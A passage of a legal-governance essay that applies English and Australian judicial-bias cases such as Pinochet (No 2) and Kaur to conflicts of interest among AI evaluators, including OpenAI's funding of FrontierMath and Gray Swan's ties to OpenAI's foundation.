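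She might also argue that her task could not affect the share price, perhaps because she was only checking a minor safeguard. This argument would carry weight under *Locabail* and the joint judgment in *Ebner*. Gaudron's approach would still exclude her, because $2 million is not modest, and this seems the better answer for evaluators. The parties to a lawsuit usually know roughly how much money is at stake before it begins, whereas an evaluator checking a minor safeguard may unexpectedly uncover a serious fault.

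An evaluator who owns shares in a rival developer can have the opposite incentive, because they might profit from a damaging report on the company under evaluation. Both courts looked at how the outcome would affect the judge's interest, so their tests could cover this evaluator. The proposal's ban would not, because it applies only to equity in the company under audit. The evaluator might still have to disclose the shares as an indirect conflict.

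### A worked example: Anthropic shares at $120

This example is hypothetical. Suppose that anyone, including an evaluator, can buy Anthropic's shares on a stock exchange for $120 each.

Two evaluators are about to test an Anthropic model, and a damaging report would cut the share price by 5%.

- Alice owns 100 Anthropic shares, worth $12,000. She would lose $600.
- Ben has $100,000 in a fund that keeps 1% of its money in Anthropic, so $1,000 of his savings is in the company. He would lose $50.

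| Approach | Alice: $600 at stake | Ben: $50 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal in *Locabail* | Disqualified, unless $600 clearly could not influence her | Probably not disqualified, because his interest is indirect and trivial |
| High Court of Australia, joint judgment | Probably disqualified, because her report could realistically affect the value of her shares | Probably not disqualified, because few observers would worry about $50 |
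| Justice Kirby | Disqualified | Not automatically disqualified, because his interest is indirect |
| Brundage and colleagues | Cannot lead the audit, but can work on it if she discloses the shares | Can probably lead it if he discloses the holding, though the standard is unsettled |

The two courts would probably reach the same results, but Alice would have more to argue about in Australia. She could say, and might well be right, that $600 is a small part of her salary and that no sensible observer would expect her to risk her reputation for it. In England the argument would end sooner, because any doubt about whether the sum is trivial would count against her. She could sell her 100 listed shares in a few minutes, so a ban on direct holdings would burden her very little. A former employee who cannot sell has a much better claim to special treatment, but also stands to gain or lose far more.

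Ben's case becomes harder if his fund specialises in technology and keeps 15% of its money in Anthropic. He would then have $15,000 in the company and would lose $750, more than Alice would. Kirby's rule would still not disqualify him automatically, because he holds the shares through a fund, and the English rule might not either if the effect on the judge has to be direct. An English court would then have to apply the test of apparent bias. The proposal would probably let him lead the audit while excluding Alice, so the High Court's complaint that the automatic rule is too narrow seems justified in this case. An evaluator could avoid the problem by limiting how much each person can have at stake, including through funds.

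Such a limit would also let evaluators keep working if they acquired a small holding by accident, such as one worth $50. If a stock index adds Anthropic, funds that track the index will buy Anthropic's shares, and an evaluator who holds one of those funds may acquire a stake halfway through a test without making any investment decision, much as Mandie did when his mother died.

The 5% fall is only an assumption, and an evaluator would have to choose a figure before knowing the results. The *Locabail* test depends on the effect the outcome could realistically have, so the sensible figure is the fall that would follow the worst plausible finding. If that fall were 20%, Alice would stand to lose $2,400, and Ben would stand to lose $200 in his original fund.

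## Pinochet (No 2) (1999): a judge linked to a campaigning organisation

In *Dimes*, Lord Cottenham's interest was his shares. Lord Hoffmann had no financial interest when he and four other law lords decided in November 1998 whether Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, was immune from arrest and extradition. But he was the unpaid chairman of a charity tied to Amnesty International, a human rights organisation that had argued against Pinochet in the case. The House of Lords set the decision aside and held for the first time that an interest in a cause can disqualify a judge automatically, as a financial interest does.

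### The appeal and Amnesty's part in it

Pinochet was Chile's head of state from September 1973 to March 1990. In October 1998 he was in London for medical treatment when Spain issued international warrants for his arrest, alleging torture, hostage-taking and murder. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, the senior law lord, described what followed in the House of Lords' *In re Pinochet* (1999). London magistrates issued two warrants of their own, and the High Court quashed both, the second because the court considered Pinochet immune as a former head of state. He could have flown home, but the court suspended its order so that the Crown Prosecution Service, acting for Spain, could appeal to the House of Lords.

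Amnesty, two other human rights bodies and three individuals asked to intervene, meaning to join the case as outsiders to argue a point. Three law lords, not including Hoffmann, gave permission, and Pinochet's lawyers did not object. Amnesty submitted written arguments and sent four barristers, one of whom addressed the court in support of the prosecution.

On 25 November the House ruled by three to two that Pinochet had no immunity. The law lords announced their votes on television. According to a Law Gazette column, they seemed evenly split until Hoffmann, the most junior, voted for the prosecution. He agreed with the other two judges in the majority and gave no reasons of his own.

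### How Pinochet's lawyers found out

Two of Pinochet's lawyers had heard rumours that Hoffmann's wife was connected with Amnesty, and on the evening of the ruling a speaker in Chile made the same claim on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. The lawyers raised the claim on 30 November with the Home Secretary, who had to decide whether the extradition could proceed. They also asked Amnesty's solicitors about Hoffmann's links with the organisation. The solicitors replied on 1 December that Lady Hoffmann had worked at Amnesty's headquarters since 1977, always in administrative jobs, and had taken no part in its decisions about Pinochet.

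On 7 December an anonymous caller told Pinochet's solicitors that Hoffmann himself was a director of an Amnesty charity. Amnesty's solicitors confirmed this in a letter that arrived the next day. Hoffmann chaired Amnesty International Charity Limited and had been one of its two directors since 1990. He was not a member of Amnesty and had played no part in its intervention.

The letter also disclosed that he had helped organise a 1997 fundraising appeal for a new building for Amnesty's British section. This was weaker evidence of partiality than it sounds, because Lord Bingham, one of the High Court judges who had ruled in Pinochet's favour, had helped with the same appeal, and Pinochet's solicitors had given it £1,000.

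The Home Secretary gave the allegation of bias no weight and authorised the extradition to proceed on 9 December. Pinochet petitioned the House of Lords the next day. On 17 December five law lords who had not sat on the appeal set the November ruling aside, and they published their reasons on 15 January 1999.

The House had no exact precedent for setting aside its own decision, but the prosecutors accepted that it could. No other court could correct an injustice done by the House, so Browne-Wilkinson thought it must have the power to do so itself. He limited the power to cases where a party had suffered an unfair procedure through no fault of his own. The House would not reopen a case merely because it now thought its first decision was wrong.

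### Who controlled the charity

Hoffmann's disqualification depended on how close his charity was to Amnesty, so Browne-Wilkinson examined the structure of the whole organisation. Much of that structure resulted from tax law. In 1982 the High Court held that a trust set up by Amnesty was not charitable because its purposes were political, but indicated that a trust for research into human rights could be charitable. Amnesty therefore divided the work of its London headquarters between two companies, and the charitable one was created in 1986.

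| Body | What it did | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | Campaigned worldwide. It was an association, not a company | Delegates from its national sections, who elected an International Executive Committee |
| Amnesty International Limited | Ran the headquarters and did the work that was not charitable | A board made up of Amnesty's Secretary General and two deputies, under the direction of the Executive Committee |
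| Amnesty International Charity Limited | Commissioned and paid for charitable work, such as research | The members of the Executive Committee, who were its only members and could appoint and remove its directors |

The charity commissioned Amnesty International Limited to do its research. Afterwards it received a report on what the company had spent, then voted money for whatever part of the work counted as charitable. The two companies shared at least part of their premises with Amnesty's headquarters.

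Hoffmann and his fellow director took no part in Amnesty's policy-making, but their charity had paid for work on Chile. The directors' report for 1993 listed a publication about Chile among the research the charity had commissioned. It referred to an Amnesty report that followed Chilean court cases against people accused of torture, noted that no one had been convicted that year for past abuses, and called for those responsible to be brought to justice.

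### Lord Browne-Wilkinson's reasoning

Browne-Wilkinson first considered whether Hoffmann was himself a party to the appeal. Amnesty had in practice become a party by intervening, so if Hoffmann and Amnesty were effectively the same person, he had literally judged his own case. Browne-Wilkinson decided they were not the same, because Hoffmann was closely linked to Amnesty but took no part in running it, and he, the charity and the Executive Committee were legally separate.

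Browne-Wilkinson then asked whether the charity had an interest in the result. Nobody stood to gain money from the appeal, but Amnesty, Spain and the prosecutors all wanted to establish that former heads of state have no immunity for crimes against humanity. One of the charity's stated objects, which Amnesty shared, was "to procure the abolition of torture, extra-judicial execution and disappearance". He concluded that the charity plainly had a non-pecuniary interest in defeating Pinochet's claim to immunity.

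This step is rather hasty, because a charity could work to end torture without taking a position on whether a particular former dictator should stand trial. Lord Hope gave a fuller explanation. Amnesty had campaigned for years for individual torturers to be punished as criminals, which in his view set it apart from human rights bodies that do not concern themselves with personal responsibility. The charity's support for the research on Chile tied it to that campaign more closely than its general objects did.

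The remaining question of principle was whether an interest of this kind could disqualify a judge automatically. Until then only financial and property interests had done so. Browne-Wilkinson thought this was because most civil cases are about money. The rule exists because nobody should judge his own cause. If a case concerns a cause in the ordinary sense of the word, the same reason applies to a judge who is promoting that cause together with one of the parties.

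Finally, Browne-Wilkinson considered whether it helped that Hoffmann was a director of the charity and not a member of Amnesty. He thought that a member would certainly have been disqualified, and understood Amnesty's barrister, Peter Duffy, who was the charity's other director, to have conceded this. Amnesty and its two companies were parts of one movement with the same goals, and Browne-Wilkinson saw "no room for fine distinctions" between them if justice was to be seen to be done.

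But he did go on to draw some distinctions. Counsel had warned that judges would no longer be able to hear any case involving a charity they helped. Browne-Wilkinson replied that the facts were exceptional and listed three critical elements:

1. Amnesty was a party to the appeal.
2. Amnesty had joined the appeal in order to argue for a particular result.
3. Hoffmann was a director of a charity that was closely allied to Amnesty and shared its aims in the matter.

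He said that a judge normally need worry about charity work only if he is an active trustee or director of a charity that is closely allied to a party and acting with it. A judge who chairs a cancer charity could therefore hear a patient's claim against a hospital, unless the charity or a close ally had joined the case to support one side.

The three elements are narrower than the reasoning behind them. If an ordinary member of Amnesty would have been disqualified, then disqualification cannot require an active role as a director.

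### Lord Goff's limit, and Lords Hope and Hutton on public confidence

Lord Goff agreed with Browne-Wilkinson but gave his own reasons. He thought an executive who holds no shares in an organisation could still have an interest in its lawsuits, but found this "only conceivable" if the organisation was charitable. A charity's executive is committed to its well-being and to fulfilling its objects, and can therefore have an interest in the outcome of its cases. The result followed from Hoffmann's position, and Goff stressed that it did not depend on Hoffmann holding any opinion about Pinochet's extradition.

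Goff did not explain why only charities qualify. He may have assumed that a trading company's objects are financial, so that the financial rule already covers anyone with a real stake in them. Limiting the rule to charities also fits the facts awkwardly. Amnesty itself intervened, and much of its work was too political to be charitable. Only Hoffmann's company was registered as a charity. Goff dealt with this by treating Amnesty and its two companies as one organisation in practice, but that organisation, whose interest disqualified Hoffmann, was only partly charitable.

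Lord Hope paid more attention to how the link looked. Amnesty had chosen to confront a man it had long campaigned against, and however grave the charges, he was entitled to an impartial tribunal. Hoffmann "could not be seen to be impartial", Hope said, because of the "duration" and "proximity" of his connection with Amnesty. Hope still concluded that Hoffmann had in effect judged his own cause, but duration and proximity are questions of degree, which automatic disqualification is supposed to avoid.

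Lord Hutton went furthest, saying that a judge's strong commitment to a cause, or his association with someone involved in the case, could shake public confidence as much as a shareholding, which might be small. He relied partly on *R v Fraser* (1893), in which a magistrate belonged to the council of a religious body that opposed the renewal of certain licences. The magistrate attended the meeting where the council decided to send a solicitor to oppose the renewals, and then sat on the bench that heard the solicitor. The court held that he should not have sat, although nobody doubted his good faith.

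The magistrate in *Fraser* had been present when his organisation planned its case, a much stronger link than commitment to a cause. Sedley reports in the London Review of Books that some observers thought Hutton's remark, which he quotes but attributes to Goff, a step too far. If support for a good cause disqualified a judge from every case that touched on it, it would be hard to find a competent court for a controversial case. Browne-Wilkinson's three elements avoid this problem because they require a party and a role as well as a belief.

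### His wife's job, and what he told his colleagues

Pinochet's lawyers also relied on Lady Hoffmann's job and on the fundraising appeal. Browne-Wilkinson did not rule on either. They might have mattered if Pinochet had needed to show an appearance of bias, but Lord Hoffmann's directorship disqualified him by itself.

By leaving these points open, the House also avoided having to consider the "real danger" test for apparent bias, which courts in Canada, Australia and New Zealand had rejected or modified. *Porter v Magill* replaced that test two years later. Under the new test, Lady Hoffmann's job would have been relevant, but an administrative post with no influence over the case seems a weak ground for disqualifying her husband.

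The House also did not investigate whether Hoffmann had told the other judges on the panel about his link to Amnesty. The Law Gazette column repeats a rumour that Lord Slynn, who chaired the first panel, paused at the start of the hearing because he expected Hoffmann to declare his interest. Telling the other judges would have made no difference, because the right to object belonged to the parties and nobody had told them about the link.

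### Why Pinochet had not waived his objection

The prosecutors argued that Pinochet had given up his right to complain to the House of Lords by taking the complaint to the Home Secretary first. Browne-Wilkinson rejected this for two reasons. First, the Home Secretary had no power to set aside a ruling of the House, so Pinochet never had two remedies to choose between. Second, waiver requires a person to act freely and with full knowledge of the facts. Pinochet's solicitors learned of the directorship on 8 December, the day before the Home Secretary made his decision, and even then they knew nothing about the charity's constitution or its relationship with Amnesty.

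Geoffrey Bindman, Amnesty's solicitor, pointed out in *Life on the bench revisited* (2019) that Hoffmann's directorship was a matter of public record. Anyone could have read the charity's reports at Companies House. But the prosecutors did not suggest that Pinochet's side had known about the directorship, and the House did not treat a public filing as a substitute for knowledge. This seems right, because otherwise litigants would have to search the register of companies for every judge on the panel. The outcome might have been different if Lady Hoffmann's job had been the only link, because two of Pinochet's lawyers had heard rumours about it before the ruling and had not pursued them.

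A judge can avoid most of these difficulties by disclosing the link at the start. The Independent reported that, after the ruling was set aside, the Lord Chancellor wrote to Browne-Wilkinson to stress that judges must in future disclose any links with the parties. Pinochet's lawyers then objected to a link that Lord Woolf had, and he withdrew from the panel for the rehearing. If Hoffmann had disclosed his directorship in early November, the House would probably have lost one judge from the panel instead of having to rehear the whole appeal.

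### The rehearing and Bindman's criticism

Seven law lords began to rehear the appeal on 18 January 1999 and gave judgment on 24 March. Bindman recalls that the five judges who set aside the first ruling all sat again with two others, but the official law report, ICLR's *Regina v. Bow Street Metropolitan Stipendiary Magistrate and Others, Ex parte Pinochet* (1999), lists four of the five and three other judges, omitting Lord Nolan. The seven law lords again rejected Pinochet's claim to immunity, with some modifications. The Home Secretary later let him return to Chile because doctors had found him unfit to stand trial.

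Bindman considers the second and third hearings a waste of time and money, since they did not change the outcome. He was also surprised that Browne-Wilkinson chose automatic disqualification over the test of apparent bias, which he thinks Hoffmann would have passed. He believes the law lords felt under pressure because the complaint had attracted so much publicity worldwide.

Bindman acted for one side, and the argument from the outcome is weak. Nobody could have known in December that a new panel would agree with the old one, and Hoffmann's vote had decided an otherwise tied case. Bindman is also too confident that Hoffmann would have passed the test of apparent bias. Hoffmann had spent eight years as a director of an Amnesty-controlled company that had supported research into the crimes of Pinochet's regime, and he had told neither side. A fair-minded observer could easily have seen a real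 possibility of bias.

### Meerabux (2005): compulsory membership

Lord Hope himself later doubted whether the House had needed the automatic rule. He gave the Privy Council's judgment in *Meerabux v. The Attorney General of Belize* (2005), sitting with Hoffmann and Slynn. The Privy Council, in London, was then the final court of appeal for Belize and some other Commonwealth countries.

George Meerabux was a judge of the Supreme Court of Belize. The country's Bar Association accused him of misconduct that included taking gifts or money from litigants and having an intimate relationship with a defendant whose bail he had varied. The Belize Advisory Council heard the complaints, found them proved and advised removing him from office. Its chairman, Ellis Arnold, and another member, Philip Zuniga, belonged to the Bar Association. Zuniga stood down as a precaution, but Arnold stayed because the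 constitution required the chairman to preside.

Meerabux argued that *Pinochet (No 2)* automatically disqualified Arnold because he belonged to the association that had brought the complaints. The Privy Council disagreed, finding that his membership did not meaningfully connect him with the dispute. Every practising attorney in Belize had to join the association. Arnold was not on the committee that started the complaints, had not attended the meetings about them, and had no power to influence whether the association brought them.

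Hope adopted a general rule from a textbook, *English Public Law*, that merely belonging to an association that brings proceedings does not normally disqualify a decision-maker, but active involvement in bringing those particular proceedings does. The textbook cited two Victorian cases about doctors. In one, the court held that ordinary membership of the Medical Defence Union did not disqualify a doctor, and in the other that even a seat on its committee did not when the doctor held it *ex officio* (by virtue of another post).

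This is hard to square with Browne-Wilkinson's remark that an ordinary member of Amnesty would have been disqualified. The best way to reconcile them is to say that joining Amnesty shows support for its aims, while an attorney in Belize joined the Bar Association in order to practise. But the textbook's rule covers voluntary members too, so a judge who merely paid a subscription to Amnesty would now have a good argument for sitting.

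The Privy Council also considered apparent bias and was inclined to think that an observer who knew all this would not have suspected Arnold of it. In any case, the constitution required the chairman to be qualified as a judge, so its drafters must have expected him to belong to the Bar Association.

Hope, one of the five judges who applied the automatic disqualification rule to Hoffmann, later described the decision as "a highly technical one". He thought the House would probably not have needed the rule if the modern test of apparent bias had been available in 1999.

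### Helow (2008): a member of an association outside the case

*Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* concerned a Palestinian asylum seeker who had helped lawyers investigate the 1982 Sabra and Shatila massacre. She applied for a review of her case, and Lady Cosgrove, a judge of Scotland's Court of Session, refused. As New Law Journal's *Judge "not biased" in Palestinian case* explains, Lady Cosgrove belonged to the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, which had expressed extreme views against Palestinian causes.

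The House of Lords refused to set her decision aside. The association's magazine had published the views in question, but according to a law report summary, *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), membership did not in itself imply that she shared or endorsed them. Unlike Amnesty, the association was not taking part in the case. Lord Mance mentioned automatic disqualification only briefly, as a principle that applies in other circumstances.

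The decision therefore depended on what a fair-minded observer would think, and the judges differed slightly over what should reassure that observer. NZ Criminal Law (2008), a legal blog, notes that Lord Cullen put some faith in a judge's training and experience. Lord Walker thought that a judge's association with a political cause called for caution, and that the judicial oath was not a complete answer. A court may also consider the judge's statement of what she knew at the time. It need not accept the statement at face value, though nobody can cross-examine her on it, as New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008) points out.

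*Helow* makes it difficult to rely on Hutton's broadest remark. If commitment to a cause could disqualify a judge by itself, courts would have to work out what the judge believes. In *Helow*, the House was unwilling to infer a judge's beliefs from her membership of an association that published a magazine.

### Kaur (2011): office-holders who judge their own institute's cases

Darsho Kaur was a student member of the Institute of Legal Executives, the professional body for a branch of the legal profession in England. The institute accused her of cheating in two examinations. Her disciplinary tribunal had two lay members and a serving member of the institute's governing council, according to Kingsley Napley's *E-Regulator* (2011). McFarlane (2011) notes that the institute's rules required a council member to sit. The tribunal upheld one allegation. Kaur appealed to a second tribunal, which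 included the institute's vice-president, and lost.

The Court of Appeal quashed both decisions because the vice-president's leading role in the institute gave her what Lord Justice Rix called an "inevitable interest" in its disciplinary policy, as the Law Gazette reports. The court did not need proof that she had helped to bring the case against Kaur. Rix wanted the people who govern a professional body kept separate from those who judge its members, because people can be biased without knowing it.

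Kaur's lawyers also made an argument from company law. The institute was a company whose council members were directors, and under the Companies Act 2006 a director must promote the company's success. As Corporate Law and Governance (2011) describes the argument, the vice-president therefore owed a duty to one side of the dispute she was judging. Hoffmann had been a company director too, but Browne-Wilkinson relied on the charity's objects and its links with Amnesty, not on directors' duties. The argument from duty is attractive because a court need not decide how strongly anyone believes in a cause. There is also no obvious reason for it to stop at charities, as Goff would have done.

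A fair hearing was not enough to uphold the institute's decisions. In a passage quoted in *Kaur, Regina (on The Application of) v Institute of Legal Executives Appeal*, Rix held that a fair procedure cannot make up for an appearance of bias, and that a court should not ask how confident it is that the outcome was fair. Someone else therefore had to hear the evidence of cheating, even if it was strong.

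Rix also doubted whether automatic disqualification of the kind in *Pinochet (No 2)* was still separate from apparent bias. He suggested they might be two strands of one requirement, with the fair-minded observer as the test for both. He did not have to choose between the tests because he found that the vice-president failed both. His suggestion resembles what the High Court of Australia had done in *Ebner*, although *Kaur* did not involve shares and did not change the rule in *Dimes*.

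### The test for a later decision-maker

*Pinochet (No 2)* disqualifies someone from deciding a case if three conditions are met, unless the parties know the facts and agree to continue. First, an organisation in which the decision-maker has a role, or one closely allied to it, must be a party arguing for a particular result. Second, the decision-maker must help to run either body, not merely belong to it. Third, the body they help to run must share the party's aim in the dispute. If any condition is not met, a court would usually ask what a fair-minded and informed observer would think.

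Suppose a judge is about to hear a challenge to a new airport, and an environmental group has joined the case to oppose it.

- She pays the group £20 a year and does nothing else. She can probably sit after *Meerabux*, although Browne-Wilkinson would have disqualified her.
- She chairs a charity that the group controls and that pays for its research on aircraft noise. This is Hoffmann's position, and she cannot sit unless the parties waive the objection.
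- She is a trustee of an independent charity that campaigns against airports and relies on the same foundation for most of its money. The group does not control her charity, and her charity is not taking part in the case.

The third version, in which the two bodies share an aim and a funder, is the hardest because Browne-Wilkinson did not say whether a close alliance requires control. He mentioned the Executive Committee's control of Hoffmann's charity, the charity's shared premises and objects, and its payments for Amnesty's work, without ranking them. A court could treat the case as automatic disqualification or apparent bias. The same doubt would arise over an AI evaluator that shares a funder or director with a developer.

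Justice Kirby objected to extending the automatic rule beyond money because he thought that deciding whether a non-financial interest exists takes too much judgement. The later cases support him. According to the textbook quoted in *Meerabux*, an office-holder is normally disqualified by involvement in the particular proceedings, yet the vice-president in *Kaur* was disqualified without any. A Victorian court allowed a doctor to sit despite his seat on a committee, while a modern court quashed the decision of a tribunal that included a council member. Each result may be right on its facts, but together they don't let a judge tell whether she is disqualified as quickly as she can by checking her shareholdings.

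Adopting Rix's single test would not remove the uncertainty. *Apparent bias*, a commentary on *Helow*, reports that the House of Lords had considered the observer test seven times by 2008, and describes a heated debate over its exact scope. Sedley adds that, since *Pinochet*, British judges have faced many weak or tactical requests to stand down.

In most cases the choice of test will not change the result, because anyone who helps to run an organisation allied to a party will usually look partial too. It could matter if the decision-maker was unaware of the link. Suppose the judge who chairs the research charity does not know that the group has joined the airport case, perhaps because its lawyers filed their arguments late and she has not yet read them. An observer would have little reason to suspect her of favouring the group in any ruling she made before finding out. The automatic rule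 would still apply, and the ruling could be set aside.

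## FrontierMath and Gray Swan: evaluators linked to a developer

Lord Hoffmann's charity shared Amnesty's aims, and Amnesty's leaders controlled it. An evaluator's link to a developer is usually looser and more commercial. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a research organisation, to build a mathematics test called FrontierMath and then announced a record score on it. Gray Swan, a security company, tests OpenAI's models, and a Gray Swan founder sits on the board of the charity that controls OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, publishes tests of AI models and campaigns against a developer, Anthropic.

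### Who paid for FrontierMath, and who had the answers

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. It measures capability rather than safety, so a developer wants a high score. Epoch launched it in November 2024, when the leading models could solve about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, scored 25%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's part in funding the benchmark became public only then.

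Epoch had agreed not to name OpenAI publicly without the company's permission. It asked for permission before the November launch but received it only in time for the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or who had the answers. The following month a contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that nobody had told the contributors about the funding even in December. The contractor said most of them had believed Epoch would keep the questions and answers private and run every test itself.

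Epoch AI gave the missing details in a reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except for a reserved set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was still finalising that set, so when OpenAI announced its score, nobody could check it against a finished set of problems whose solutions OpenAI had never held.

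Epoch AI defended the partnership but admitted that it had communicated badly. A test of this quality is expensive to build, and Epoch had approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI. It remained free to test any company's models and publish the results. The agreement had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and it accepted that it should have told them more systematically. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. OpenAI said it had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. Epoch said OpenAI had also agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the material.

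### Epoch and the three elements from Pinochet

An evaluation has no litigants, so Lord Browne-Wilkinson's three elements must be adapted. The closest equivalent to a party is the developer whose model is being tested, and it argues for a result when it claims that the model is capable or safe. OpenAI fits that description. The third element is missing, because nothing public suggests that the people who run Epoch also help to run OpenAI or an allied body. Epoch sold OpenAI a set of problems under a contract. OpenAI wanted a high score, whereas Epoch describes its mission as accurate measurement. The automatic rule for causes therefore does not apply, and the rule for money would apply only if the score could affect what Epoch earned.

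Epoch would find the test of apparent bias harder to pass. The observer would know that OpenAI owned the problems, that Epoch could not share them with Google or Anthropic without OpenAI's written permission, and that OpenAI went on to commission harder problems from Epoch. If Epoch had published a ranking in December 2024 with o3 at the top, he could easily have seen a real possibility of bias. He would worry less about the problems themselves, because many of the mathematicians did not know who was paying and so cannot have written them to please OpenAI.

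The other difficulty with FrontierMath is that a developer with the answers can raise its score by training on them, even if the evaluator is impartial. The 50 reserved problems are a better remedy for this than disqualifying the evaluator, because a model that had learned the other solutions would probably do noticeably worse on the reserved ones. OpenAI would still have the 50 questions and could pay someone to solve them, but it would have to do so deliberately.

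### Gray Swan and its chief scientist

Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. It red-teams models, attacking them to find their weaknesses, and sells protection against such attacks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan helps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to stress-test models before release. Gray Swan also runs the Arena, a public contest in which people win money by tricking models into breaking their rules. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and another developer, Reflection AI, sponsored $300,000 in prizes for the October 2026 round. In private contests for developers, vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards.

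Gray Swan uses its ties to developers to promote itself. It raised $40 million from investors in May 2026, and its announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), advertises that 11 recent system cards cite its work, including cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, is Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist. He also chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the model developer, OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI names him as chair and gives the committee authority to halt a release. It bars the chair from OpenAI Group's board but lets him attend its meetings. He was still chair in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced a new committee member.

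By his own account, Kolter has used this authority. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he would not say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his court testimony from the following May that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information.

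When Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, the company publicly described him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. OpenAI promised the Attorney General that it would have robust conflict-of-interest policies, but Not For Private Gain found that it had not disclosed what they say. Neither OpenAI nor Gray Swan appears to have published terms for Kolter's recusal when his roles conflict, though there may be a private arrangement. Neither appears to have replied publicly to the suggestion that he has a conflict. The watchdogs also seem to have overlooked the question, since their list of six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market leaves him out.

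By contrast, Dan Hendrycks, another founder of Gray Swan and the director of the Center for AI Safety, decided in 2024 to give up his stake. The company's website listed him at the time as an adviser. Had he stayed, Gray Swan would now have one founder on the board of OpenAI's charity and another leading an organisation that campaigns against Anthropic, while testing both companies' models. Divestment removes his financial interest in the company's contracts but leaves any influence he has as an adviser.

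### Could Kolter evaluate an OpenAI model?

Suppose that Kolter personally helps Gray Swan to test OpenAI's next model. OpenAI Group is in the position of a party, and he helps to run the charity that controls it. It is less obvious that the charity shares the company's aim. Their stated aims are closer than those in *Pinochet (No 2)*, because the California Attorney General required the company's mission to be identical to the charity's. But Browne-Wilkinson was concerned with aims in the particular dispute, and Kolter has a good argument that these differ, because the company wants to release its model, while his committee exists to stop the release if the model is unsafe.

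That answer is stronger before the committee has approved a release than afterwards. Once the committee has accepted the safeguards, a test that finds a serious fault also shows that the committee made a mistake, so its chairman has a reason to hope that the test finds nothing. His position then resembles that of the vice-president in *Kaur*, whose stake in her institute's policy disqualified her.

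Kolter is also a director of the whole charity, and the charity's wealth depends on the company. Not For Private Gain puts its stake in OpenAI Group at roughly $190 billion. A finding that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the charity about $1.9 billion, nearly twice the $1 billion minimum that, in March 2026, it planned to spend over the following year. The company's charter requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety. Outsiders cannot see whether directors do so, and the automatic rule exists for interests whose effect nobody can see. An English court that applied *Pinochet (No 2)* here would probably disqualify him.

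As far as anyone has disclosed, none of Kolter's colleagues at Gray Swan helps to run OpenAI's charity, so the automatic rule would reach them only if the court treated the company as a single decision-maker. The observer would ask how much influence Kolter has over their work. A chief scientist normally has a good deal, and an employee might hesitate to say publicly that Kolter's committee had approved a dangerous model. Gray Swan could answer much of this concern by keeping him out of every OpenAI project and saying so. The Arena's design also helps, because contestants earn prizes for breaking the model, but someone at Gray Swan still chooses the scenarios and decides what counts as a break.

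If Gray Swan tests an Anthropic model, OpenAI is not under test and makes no argument, so the automatic rule does not apply even to Kolter. Anthropic might still dislike having a director of OpenAI's charity involved in attacks on its unreleased models, since a bad result for Anthropic could help OpenAI. An observer could reasonably share that concern. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Gray Swan, and OpenAI announced Kolter's connection with Gray Swan years ago, so in legal terms they have probably waived any objection. Their waiver would not cover members of the public who rely on the results, because those people have not agreed to it.

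The OpenAI Foundation has already published a solution to the same problem in the case of Paul Christiano, the new member of the committee. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body. The Foundation says that in his government job he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from every model evaluation. The second recusal covers evaluations of rivals' models, which the Pinochet elements do not. His recusal takes him away from a lot of useful work, but it leaves little to argue about. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". They can do that only if they trust whoever does the verifying.

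Kolter's interests could also conflict inside OpenAI. Gray Swan's findings appear in OpenAI's system cards, so his committee may have to decide how much weight to give them. If he owns shares in Gray Swan, as co-founders usually do, he has a financial reason to rate its work highly. Gray Swan advertises its place in system cards, so it would be embarrassing for the company if OpenAI's own safety committee decided its tests were inadequate. Whether the automatic rule for financial interests applied would depend on how directly the decision affected Gray Swan's income. He could avoid the question by taking no part in the decision.

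### An evaluator that also sells the remedy

Gray Swan's commercial position raises a separate question of apparent bias. According to Link, the company uses attacks collected in the Arena to train two products: Shade, which attacks models automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks attacks. If Gray Swan tests a system that Cygnal protects, it is assessing its own product and has an incentive to report favourably. It has the opposite incentive when it tests an unprotected system, since an alarming report may help to sell Cygnal.

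*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post about companies that sell training data to developers and also rank their models, tried to measure how this double role can distort results even when everyone acts in good faith. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the staff of two such companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then both compared the new models' replies to 805 other questions. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61% of the time. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers only 51% of the time, but Claude preferred that model just 39% of the time.

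The experiment involved no money and no people, so it did not test whether evaluators favour paying clients. It shows only that a judge may prefer work that resembles its own. An evaluator could have the same blind spot if its attacks and defences came from the same data, because Cygnal would be best at stopping the attacks that Gray Swan already knew about. Under English law, the observer would judge this. The post proposes that evaluators publish a statement of their financial incentives. Kolter is among those thanked for comments.

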